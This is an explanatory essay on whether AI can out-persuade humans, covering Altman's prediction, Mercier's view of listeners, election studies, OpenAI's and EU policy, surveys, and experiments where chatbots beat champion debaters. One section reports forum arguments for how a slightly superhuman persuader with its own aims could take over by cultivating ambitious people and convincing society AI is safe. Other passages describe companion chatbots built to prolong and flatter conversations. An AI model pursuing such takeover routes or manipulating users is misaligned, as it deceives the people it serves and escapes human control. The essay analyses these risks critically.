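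Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most quoted prediction on 25 October 2023. In a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gave no reasons and did not say whether "superhuman" meant better than an average person, better than the best salesman alive, or something much more extreme. His company also sells chatbots, so a warning about how powerful they will become is also a claim about its product.

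Some commentators think Sam Altman's prediction has already come true. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) points to the dangers of chatbots that win users over by seeming to understand them. That might bear out his warning about strange outcomes, but it doesn't show that chatbots are superhuman persuaders, because human flatterers also win over lonely people.

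In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that most thinkers on AI safety fear either a bad person using AI or an AI that takes over on purpose. He finds it scarier that models could take over by accident. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from the world, there might come a day when it "subtly convinces you of something" with no intention behind it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

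This is the indifference worry applied to a whole society. If everybody's opinions drifted the same way, the drift would be hard to detect because nobody would be left unaffected for comparison. So an absence of visible effects does little to refute Altman, but nothing has yet happened that clearly supports him.

### The argument for superpersuasion

The statements above contain few reasons, but combined with the more careful writing around them, they form a reasonable argument for alarm, which starts with knowledge. A good persuader needs a fact for each objection, and a model trained on much of the internet has more facts available than any canvasser. It can also find the facts that favor its case, a task that Wojtowicz showed to be hard in the worst case.

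A company can also run millions of copies of a model at once, and unlike human persuaders, they don't need rest or a salary. Burtell and Woodside think this could change how public opinion shifts. A new idea usually spreads as some people persuade others, which takes time and gives opponents a chance to reply. Someone who could address millions of people individually might produce a large shift before political institutions reacted. They could also create thousands of fake supporters online, and because people tend to conform to those around them, an idea that only looked popular might become popular.

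Another concern is the relationship between the machine and its user. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first built at Microsoft, which had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its makers designed it to prolong conversations and reported that an average session lasted 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user asking such a companion what to have for dinner, and the companion suggesting a restaurant that has paid to be mentioned. After a televised political debate, the companion could ask what the user thought of it and then cast doubt on one of the candidates.

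The strongest part of the argument is that AI could get more practice at persuasion than a person can. A politician gives perhaps a few hundred speeches a year and gets vague feedback on them. An AI company could try many versions of a message, record which ones worked, and train the next model on the results. In principle, it could repeat this until the model was more persuasive than any human.

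The gain from writing many messages and choosing the best one depends on how much their effects differ. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve, with an average of 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement and a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 100 messages would typically have an effect of about 3.3 points, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so writing a hundred times as many messages adds roughly two-thirds of a point. Finding the best one would also require large tests. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test needs about 39,000 people per message to detect a half-point difference reliably.

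A local campaign could never afford this, but a company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people might. It could also learn general lessons across messages without testing each one. And the persuasiveness of messages may not follow a bell curve. If a few messages are vastly better than the rest, a long search could find one that no human has ever thought of. People who believe in superpersuasion are in effect assuming that such messages exist.

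The machine also has to practise on people. Researchers at Meta found this with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and need allies. According to Burtell and Woodside, a program that had learned a version without messages by playing against copies of itself did extremely badly alongside programs trained on human games. Its successor, Cicero, learned from human data and could exchange messages. It came first in an eight-game online tournament with 21 people, who found out only afterwards that one of the players was a machine. But success is easier to measure in Diplomacy than in most of life. Companies can easily measure clicks, ratings and the length of a conversation, but changes in someone's settled convictions are much harder to measure. A model might therefore become superb at keeping people talking and only moderately good at changing their minds.

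Each of these steps gives the machine an advantage in something that helps persuasion, such as knowledge or practice, but none establishes how much more persuasive the machine would become. Chess has no known ceiling near the human level, so better players keep winning. In persuasion, the listener decides, and a perfect case for the café might still fail with a bank manager who never lends to cafés.

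There is also an argument from evolution that machines should surpass people at mathematics well before they surpass them at persuasion. Humans have competed for allies and mates by talking for a very long time, so natural selection has probably made them good at it, but it never selected anyone for skill at advanced mathematics. However, natural selection shaped speakers who could remember only so much and talk to only so many people, and machines don't have those limits.

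### Whether slightly better than human would be enough

Some contributors to online forums about AI risk think the upper limit on AI's persuasiveness hardly matters. They argue that a machine with its own aims could gain enormous power even if it were only a little more persuasive than humans.

Their main evidence is history. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took control of large countries with ordinary human brains, so taking over a country does not require superhuman persuasion. An AI could work through other people, advising several ambitious ones at once, dropping those who failed and giving more help to those who made progress. It could also wait years for a war or a slump, just as Lenin spent years failing before a war gave him his opportunity. It would not need a mass following at first. If it won over the head of one large AI company, it would gain influence over software that programmers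 everywhere use and over a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Some people have already damaged their own lives for the sake of a chatbot's persona, so an AI would have some potential recruits.

One objection is that societies fight back. People who notice a new form of influence grow suspicious, warn each other and pass laws, whereas a hacker's trick works on every copy of a program until somebody repairs it. Would-be dictators have also always faced rivals who wanted the same power, and if everyone has access to persuasive software, so do the rivals. Those who defend the warning reply, correctly, that this competition has failed before, especially during crises. But it usually works, and the warning holds only if a machine can overcome it fairly reliably.

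The historical examples also have a selection problem. Thousands of people have wanted to be Napoleon, and we remember the one who succeeded. If his success depended mainly on circumstances, copying his skill would not reproduce it. Backing many candidates at once is a sensible way to guard against bad luck, but each additional candidate could expose the plan. The dictators also had soldiers, parties and police, and many of their followers had their own reasons for joining. Since rhetoric was only one factor, their careers cannot show how much power slightly better rhetoric would bring.

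Another objection is that if such a machine still needed people to run power stations and build robots, it would have to govern through them, much as a human ruler does. A forum writer answered that it would persuade everyone that AI was safe and get them to build the robots. He added that if AI really were safe, the same events would probably follow, except for the takeover at the end. This makes the scenario frightening and almost impossible to check in advance.

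The argument is strongest as a reply to people who dismiss the danger because no machine can hypnotise a crowd, since an AI could be dangerous with far less persuasive power than that. But it assumes an AI that has long-term aims of its own and is free to pursue them in secret. Most of the danger comes from those two traits, which would be alarming even in an AI only as persuasive as a competent lobbyist.

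### Mercier's case that people are not gullible

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that the whole debate underrates listeners. He reasons that if believing other people had usually harmed our ancestors, natural selection would have favoured those who stopped listening, and communication would have died out. Because it survived, he concludes that listeners must have had ways of sorting useful messages from harmful ones, which he calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. When unsure, they tend to keep their old opinion, so he thinks their typical mistake is stubbornness.

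Mercier supports this with famous cases of supposed mass credulity. He argues that Nazi propaganda worked mainly where antisemitism was already strong, and could even backfire elsewhere. Many Americans claimed to believe that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child-abuse ring, but almost all did nothing about it. One man went there with a rifle, and some others left bad reviews online. Mercier concludes that people often profess wild beliefs without treating them as facts, and that they pick the ones that justify what they already wanted to do or say.

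McKenna bases his doubts about superhuman persuasion on Mercier's argument. He is responding to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who has warned about "hyper-persuasive" AI. McKenna admits that he has not proved his point and claims only that there are good reasons to believe it.

The case is persuasive about strangers who want something but less so about chatbots, because each part of vigilance depends on something a chatbot can alter. Checking a claim against prior beliefs protects people from other people's bad ideas, but it doesn't protect the café owner, who had the bad idea himself. Weighing the reasons requires some knowledge of the subject, which the crowd in Gorgias's boast lacked. Judging the speaker's competence depends on past experience, which for many chatbot users has been good. Hinton told One Decision that when he wonders about something he asks a chatbot and believes the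 answer, "which I probably shouldn't, but usually it's right". This is a reasonable way to form trust, but it means that Hinton, an expert on the dangers of persuasive machines, has partly stopped checking their answers.

Interests are harder still to judge. Altman told Conversations with Tyler that people consistently named ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from a large technology company. He thought that taking money to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be catastrophic for that trust. This gives a company good reason to be honest and fits Mercier's view that deceivers lose their audience. But users have to notice the deception first, and a traveller who enjoyed the worse hotel may never learn that a better one was ranked below it.

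Vigilance can also do harm. People who set aside every argument they can't fault, as the bank manager in Adams's novel should have done, may come to consider only whether the speaker seems to be on their side. That would make good ideas as well as bad ones harder to spread by argument.

### What happens in elections

Election campaigns test Mercier's view on a large scale, because they spend fortunes trying to change minds. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns chose at random which voters to contact, for example by visiting, phoning or writing to them. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before polling day sometimes seemed to work, but the effect had faded by the time people voted. Campaigns did better in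 primaries and in votes on single issues, where voters can't simply follow their party.

Online advertising has done little better. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with two million voters during the 2020 American presidential election, in which a campaign spent about $9 million over eight months on advertisements against Donald Trump. The advertisements had no detectable effect on average turnout, though they may have slightly raised it among people leaning towards Biden and lowered it among people leaning towards Trump.

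These results are strong evidence that one more leaflet will not change how someone votes for president. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of persuasion. Voters in presidential elections have strong loyalties and have heard plenty from both sides, while the café owner's bank manager has no loyalty to either side and has heard only one. The format also matters. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla tested doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in which canvassers asked people in Miami to think about times when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. A chatbot can hold a conversation, so it may be more like those canvassers than a leaflet.

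Many people expected AI to wreck the elections of 2024. The Oxford Internet Institute quotes forecasts of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and the view that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared faked videos of politicians to an atomic bomb, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a fake President Biden voice discouraged them from voting, and Trump circulated an AI-generated picture of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results.

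Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on elections. Mass persuasion is difficult whatever tools a campaign uses, and voters with endless other things to read and watch are hard to reach. Simon and Altay also consider politicians' own willingness to lie and break other norms more important than any forgery. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders similarly argue, in Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*, that the feared "death of truth" did not arrive, although Schneier considers the fake Biden calls significant.

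The forecasters of 2023 were wrong about 2024, and that should count against similar forecasts. But they had mostly predicted a flood of fakes. The fact that forged pictures didn't decide elections that year is weak evidence about chatbots that argue with people one at a time, since few campaigns had used chatbots that way.

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that experiments have shown real persuasion by chatbots. He mentions a recent preprint in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money, and says he would have doubted this five years ago. He now argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, and that the bottlenecks are getting people's attention and changing views they already hold.

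The estimates he cites support his point about cost. Zhongren Chen and colleagues calculated that a campaign using language models would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 using traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but generating the text costs almost nothing, and nearly all the remaining money goes on finding people and getting them to listen.

Attention is a bottleneck only for persuaders who have to find an audience. Altman said in 2025 that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week. These users chose to come to it, often with a question and no firm opinion about the answer. Simon's argument is therefore a good reply to fears about political campaigns, but a much weaker one to fears about flattery or the accidental influence Altman described.

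### Company policies and laws

OpenAI treated persuasion as a serious danger in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 plan for checking new models for catastrophic risks. The framework tracked four abilities: persuasion, cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous action. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical, and promised not to release a model that still rated high or critical with safeguards in place. A model would rate critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o just inside the medium level for persuasion and low for the other three.

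In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Its revised framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

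This is reasonable in part, because a slow shift in opinion is unlike a biological weapon and is hard to predict with a test before release. But a ban on campaigning and a search for misuse only work against users who break the rules, and the accidental influence that Altman described to Cowen six months later doesn't involve such a user. Only the rules for the model's own behaviour could address it, and OpenAI writes those rules and decides whether its models follow them. Hinton has called for outside control of AI in general. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports his proposal for an agency like the American drug regulator, which would require companies to prove statistically that a model did more good than harm before releasing it. To apply that test to persuasion, the agency would first have to decide which changes of mind were harmful.

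The European Union has tried to define harmful AI persuasion by law. Article 5 of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

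The conditions protect ordinary advertising and honest argument, but they also leave much else outside the law. A change of opinion is not enough, because the law covers decisions and harm. If the café owner lost his savings, that would be significant harm, but he would still have to show that the chatbot had used a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique and that he would not have signed the lease without it. A plan that was merely fluent and flattering would probably not be covered, especially since he already wanted to sign.

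Burtell and Woodside considered four remedies: prohibition, making AI systems identify themselves, building truthful ones, and legal action. They judged that none would be completely effective. Harari would require every AI system to identify itself as AI. This would help against fake supporters and imitated voices, which rely on people mistaking a machine for a person. It would have made no difference to Lemoine or to Weizenbaum's secretary, who both knew they were talking to a program.

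## What surveys show the public believes

Pollsters often ask people about AI, but seldom whether they fear it will talk them into something. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71 per cent thought it would make their personal information less secure. None of the published questions was about persuasion or manipulation.

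The survey question closest to this fear asked the half of adults who never use chatbots why they don't. For 45 per cent, "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason, and for another 30 per cent it was a minor one. More people gave lack of interest (60 per cent) or privacy (54 per cent) as a major reason. This distrust is almost the opposite of the fear that AI will make bad ideas convincing, because someone who expects a chatbot to be wrong is already on guard. Among people who do use chatbots, 58 per cent said it made them better informed and 10 per cent said less informed. The 58 per cent may well be right, but a user whom a chatbot had thoroughly misled would also feel better informed.

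Gottfried and colleagues also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while robots and science fiction got 8 per cent. *"Scary Robots"* (2019), by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reported a representative survey of 1,078 people in Britain, a quarter of whom thought AI meant robots. The two surveys asked different questions, so the drop from 25 to 8 per cent only suggests a change. The British survey also described eight hopes and fears about AI, which Cave and Dihal had found as pairs in fiction, and asked how people felt about each. Only an easier life and a longer one excited more people than they worried. The eight did not include a machine that argues well for falsehoods, so respondents could not report being afraid of one.

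### People who say a chatbot manipulated them

Elon University in North Carolina has asked more directly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports its May 2026 survey of 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 who used language models. Of these users, 22 per cent said they had felt manipulated. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a figure of 21 per cent among 500 users in January 2025, but a one-point difference between samples of this size is too small to show a change. In the earlier survey, 23 per cent also said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on what a language model told them.

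It is hard to know what the 22 per cent had in mind, and the true figure could be higher or lower. A user might feel manipulated because a chatbot flattered him, kept him talking or lectured him when he wanted an answer. But manipulation works best when the victim doesn't notice it, so the people a chatbot had fooled most completely would answer no.

Rainie and Anderson's sample may also be unrepresentative. They report that 65 per cent of adults had used a language model in the past week, whereas Gottfried and colleagues found three months earlier that only 49 per cent *ever* used a chatbot. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, and three months of growth probably can't either. The two teams worded their questions differently, and Rainie and Anderson may also have reached more people who like AI.

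Many users do rely on chatbots for serious matters. In the 2026 Elon survey, 29 per cent of users said a language model had played a role in a major financial decision, the kind of decision the café owner was making. More than half thought the models were smarter than themselves. Two-thirds said they checked answers against other sources, although 73 per cent said they followed a model's recommendations at least sometimes. F-Secure (2026) surveyed 750 people in each of the United States and Britain and found that 35.5 per cent of chatbot users rarely or never check answers that sound confident. The company sells security software and has an interest in alarming findings, so the figure is at best a rough guide. If it is roughly right, a confident tone is enough to stop a third of users from checking, and language models can produce that tone for any answer.

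### Surveys outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew Research Center asked. In the median country 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, and in South Korea only 16 per cent were. A Pew survey of 3,488 people in June 2026 put the American figure at 52 per cent. These surveys measure general concern about AI, which may have much more to do with jobs and privacy than with persuasion.

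Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Sixty-four per cent were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections, and 70 per cent were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have produced it. The election question is about fakes and automated accounts, so someone could agree with it without believing that a chatbot argues well. Earlier polling from the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa, cited by the Munich Security Conference, found steep rises in the perceived risk of AI and of enemy disinformation campaigns, but these are also different from the risk of AI persuasion.

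### Worry before the 2024 election

*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, is one of the few studies of where such fears come from. It used a survey of 1,000 American adults from August 2023, more than a year before the 2024 presidential election. The polling firm Dynata filled quotas to match the population rather than drawing a random sample. Asked how concerned they were "that AI could be used to spread misinformation" during the campaign, 44.6 per cent of respondents said they were very concerned and 38.8 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 83.4 per cent. Only 9.5 per cent were not concerned, and the rest didn't know.

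The question made concern easy to express, because almost any technology could be used to spread misinformation and "somewhat" was the mildest option for expressing concern. A respondent might also have been thinking of forged photographs, which don't need to contain an argument.

Yan and colleagues found no clear difference in worry between people who had used tools such as ChatGPT and those who had not, though they had expected users to be less worried. People who could name the latest version of ChatGPT were somewhat less worried, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. People who saw news about AI more often were more likely to be concerned. Each step up a seven-step scale, from never seeing such news to seeing it several times an hour, was associated with 1.28 times the odds of being concerned. The odds in the whole sample were about five to one, so for a typical respondent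 one step would correspond to a rise in the probability of concern from roughly 83 to 87 per cent.

Television was the only individual source of AI news that clearly predicted concern, and the link was strongest among people aged 65 and over. Television may have frightened viewers, but people already worried about AI may also watch more news about it. Yan and colleagues did not measure the programmes' content, and they acknowledge that other differences between viewers and non-viewers could explain the result. Their finding about users may also be out of date, since only about a third of their sample had tried any such tool, but more recent Pew data are consistent with it. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, and 48 per cent of them expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 40 per cent of all adults.

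More than four-fifths of these respondents were worried about AI and the election, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* found little sign afterwards that AI had affected the outcome. We can't learn how persuasive AI is from a survey of fear, because respondents have not measured its effects and many are repeating what they heard on the news. For the same reason, the low level of worry in a country such as South Korea doesn't show that its chatbots are harmless.

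Few Americans seem to want political guidance from a chatbot. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, 8 per cent of 5,273 adults surveyed said they were using one for election information, mainly to learn about candidates or check facts (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

### Thinking that other people are gullible

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to think that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. One of his examples came from the battle of Iwo Jima in the Second World War. Japanese forces dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers under white officers, telling the men that this was a white man's war and that they should surrender or desert. The officers withdrew the unit the next day, clearly because they expected the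 leaflets to work. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had influenced the soldiers.

In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023), Sacha Altay, who also co-wrote *Don't Panic (Yet)*, and Alberto Acerbi tested whether alarm about misinformation comes from thinking that other people are easier to mislead than oneself. They ran two surveys in Britain and repeated both in the United States, with about 300 people in each. The strongest and most reliable predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was how much more vulnerable to it they thought others were than themselves. Their opinion of distant strangers mattered more than their opinion of family and friends. Dislike of new technology predicted alarm only weakly and inconsistently. People who were more worried were also more willing to like and share alarming stories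 about misinformation, which would help such stories spread.

The gap between how gullible people think they are and how gullible they think others are fits Mercier's view that listeners are less gullible than most of us suppose, but it doesn't prove that the alarm is exaggerated. Most people can't be much harder to fool than most other people, so some of these judgments must be wrong. People might be overestimating how gullible strangers are, or they might be underestimating their own gullibility, in which case the public is too complacent. Both errors would produce the same gap, and only an experiment that measures how much people's views change can distinguish them.

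Researchers have found similar gaps with AI. In three studies in the United States and Singapore, Saifuddin Ahmed (2023) found that people expected deepfakes (realistic forgeries of video or sound) to influence others more than themselves. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans expected ChatGPT to have worse effects on others than on themselves. Neither result directly tests the fear that AI will make bad ideas sound convincing, because a deepfake may not argue for anything and a chatbot can do harm without persuading anyone.

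The recent polls contain weaker hints of the same thing. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but 31 per cent expected it to be bad for them personally. Someone with a secure job could reasonably expect AI to harm society but not them. Rainie and Anderson found that 55 per cent of adults were not confident that others would keep their ability to think critically, while 42 per cent of users said AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8 per cent said it had made it worse. The contrast is striking, but it isn't a clean comparison, because the first question is about other people's future and the second is about the respondent's own past.

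### What changes when people know it is a machine

*From political speeches to songs* (Kennedy, 2025) reports a Pew survey that asked Americans how they would react to learning that AI had been involved in seven things, including a speech, a painting and a news article. Reactions leaned negative in all seven cases, though many people had no opinion. In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked what people would want to rely on for medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans. 81 per cent chose AI and a human together, and only 3 per cent chose AI alone. An academic quoted in the release saw this as distrust, but people also seek second opinions from doctors they trust.

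In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find a message less persuasive when they are told that AI wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A language model had written every message, but the researchers told some readers that it came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw one believed it. A label less flattering than "expert AI model" might have reduced the messages' effect more.

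In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rated headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when a label said that AI had generated them. The AI label had only a third as large an effect as labelling a headline false, and it lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones. Because a headline gives no reasons, readers have little to judge it by except its source, whereas a policy message gives them an argument, which they seem to judge in much the same way whoever wrote it. Having every AI system identify itself, as Harari proposes, might therefore do little to weaken a bad argument from a chatbot.

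Telling people about a chatbot's *motives* has more effect. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, had 310 people try a mental health chatbot that ran on either GPT-3 or a version of Weizenbaum's ELIZA. They told one group that the chatbot had caring motives, another that it had manipulative motives, and a third that it had none, whichever program they were using. Of those told it was caring, 88 per cent believed it, but only 44 per cent of those told it was manipulative did. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated it as more trustworthy and more effective. The effect was stronger with GPT-3, presumably because it could respond to a friendly user in kind.

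Trust ratings don't measure whether AI changes people's minds, although in some experiments people who trust AI more also change their beliefs more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured persuasion directly in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief that each of them held about economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. The conversation changed their minds 28 per cent less than it changed the minds of people who had read something neutral, and they argued back more. Because ChatGPT was correcting mistakes, the warning helped people hold on to false beliefs.

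## Experiments on how far AI can change minds

Well over 100,000 people have taken part in experiments that measure how far AI can change minds. The early experiments found, on average, little difference between AI and human persuaders, but in the newest, chatbots beat champion debaters.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Nearly all of these experiments follow one plan. A volunteer reads a statement, such as "The council should close the high street to cars", and rates her agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns her at random either to a persuader or to a control group, whose members might chat with a bot about something that has nothing to do with politics. Afterwards she rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is

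effect = average final rating of the persuaded group − average final rating of the control group.

The control group matters because people often give a different answer the second time for no particular reason. If the persuaded group's average rating goes from 40 to 52 and the control group's from 40 to 42, the estimated effect of persuasion is 10 points rather than 12. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers identify who initially disagreed with the statement.

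The same average effect can come from very different changes in individual people. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot, all of them start at 40 on a 100-point scale of agreement, and the control group doesn't move. If everyone ends at 50, the effect is 10 points, but nobody has moved beyond being undecided. If 80 people don't change and the other 20 jump to 90, the effect is also 10 points, but the chatbot has made 20 firm converts. A councillor counting votes would want to know which had happened, and she couldn't work it out from the average alone.

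Most of the experiments below measure how far a chatbot can move opinion on policies and candidates about which reasonable people disagree. Someone who moves ten points towards supporting a traffic ban may have heard good reasons for it. Other researchers have had chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories, which is a better test of whether AI can make a bad idea convincing.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

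*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, in which the researchers recorded the design and planned analysis before collecting data. They matched 6,923 people with a chatbot or a human persuader, without telling them which, for 18,978 typed conversations. Three of the experiments dealt with ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The chatbots ran on six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to rely on information.

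The researchers recruited four groups of human opponents, three of them for their skill or experience. The first was 132 online workers picked more or less at random. The second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who competed in a four-round tournament to change strangers' minds. The third was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The fourth was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

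| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The chatbots moved people by about 13 points, four more than the most persuasive individual debater or online worker. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a person. The chatbots' lead was a little larger among people who knew less about the issue.

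Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the chatbot that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their old conversations, each marked with how far it had moved the other person. They could also see what the chatbot would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance, and the chatbot's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

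The researchers also added a slower chatbot, because the debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half over each one, while the original chatbots wrote 294 words almost instantly. The slower chatbot took about as long as a debater and wrote about as much. With these limits, the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

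This is the most informative result in the paper because it helps to explain the chatbots' advantage. Held to the same speed and length, they argued no better than a coached debater. They won by showing the reader several times as much text in the same quarter of an hour. This was arguably unfair to the debaters, especially as the software stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. But speed is one of the things people fear about chatbots, and outside an experiment nobody is likely to slow them down.

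AI has therefore achieved Altman's "superhuman persuasion", if he meant beating the best human persuaders that researchers could recruit, in typed conversation. A stronger form of superpersuasion, the ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything, was roughly OpenAI's old standard for a critical risk. That would require an effect far larger than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 people had a conversation and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser added 6.6 pence to the average gift, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 added 21.3 pence, more than three times as much (nearly three times in the first version of the paper, from June 2026). The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true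 effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The chatbot's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain. The chatbot got about six more people in every hundred to give something, and those who gave were more generous.

This is probably the result that surprised Felix Simon. It shows that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say. But it is easy to give away part of a pound received only a few minutes earlier, and canvassers who are used to talking may be less persuasive when typing.

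### The number of claims

The most likely reason for the chatbots' success is the number of factual claims they can fit into a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already reached this conclusion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, they had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the other person's moral values.

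The most persuasive instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, the kind of doorstep conversation that had reduced prejudice in Miami, did worse than the simple instruction when a chatbot used it. The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

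The experiments against human experts fit this pattern. The chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, and the slower chatbot made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect among 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, and was a better predictor than the number of words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the chatbot down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about seven.

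The evidence is good but not conclusive. A figure like 89 per cent is much easier to reach with 13 averages than with thousands of individuals, and slowing a chatbot down changes the pace and length of its replies as well as the number of claims. Nobody knows why claims help. Each one may add a little to the case, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader. Readers may also not weigh the claims at all, and just assume that anybody with so many facts must have a strong case. In that case, a fifth page of market statistics in the café owner's plan could help win the loan even if the bank manager skipped it.

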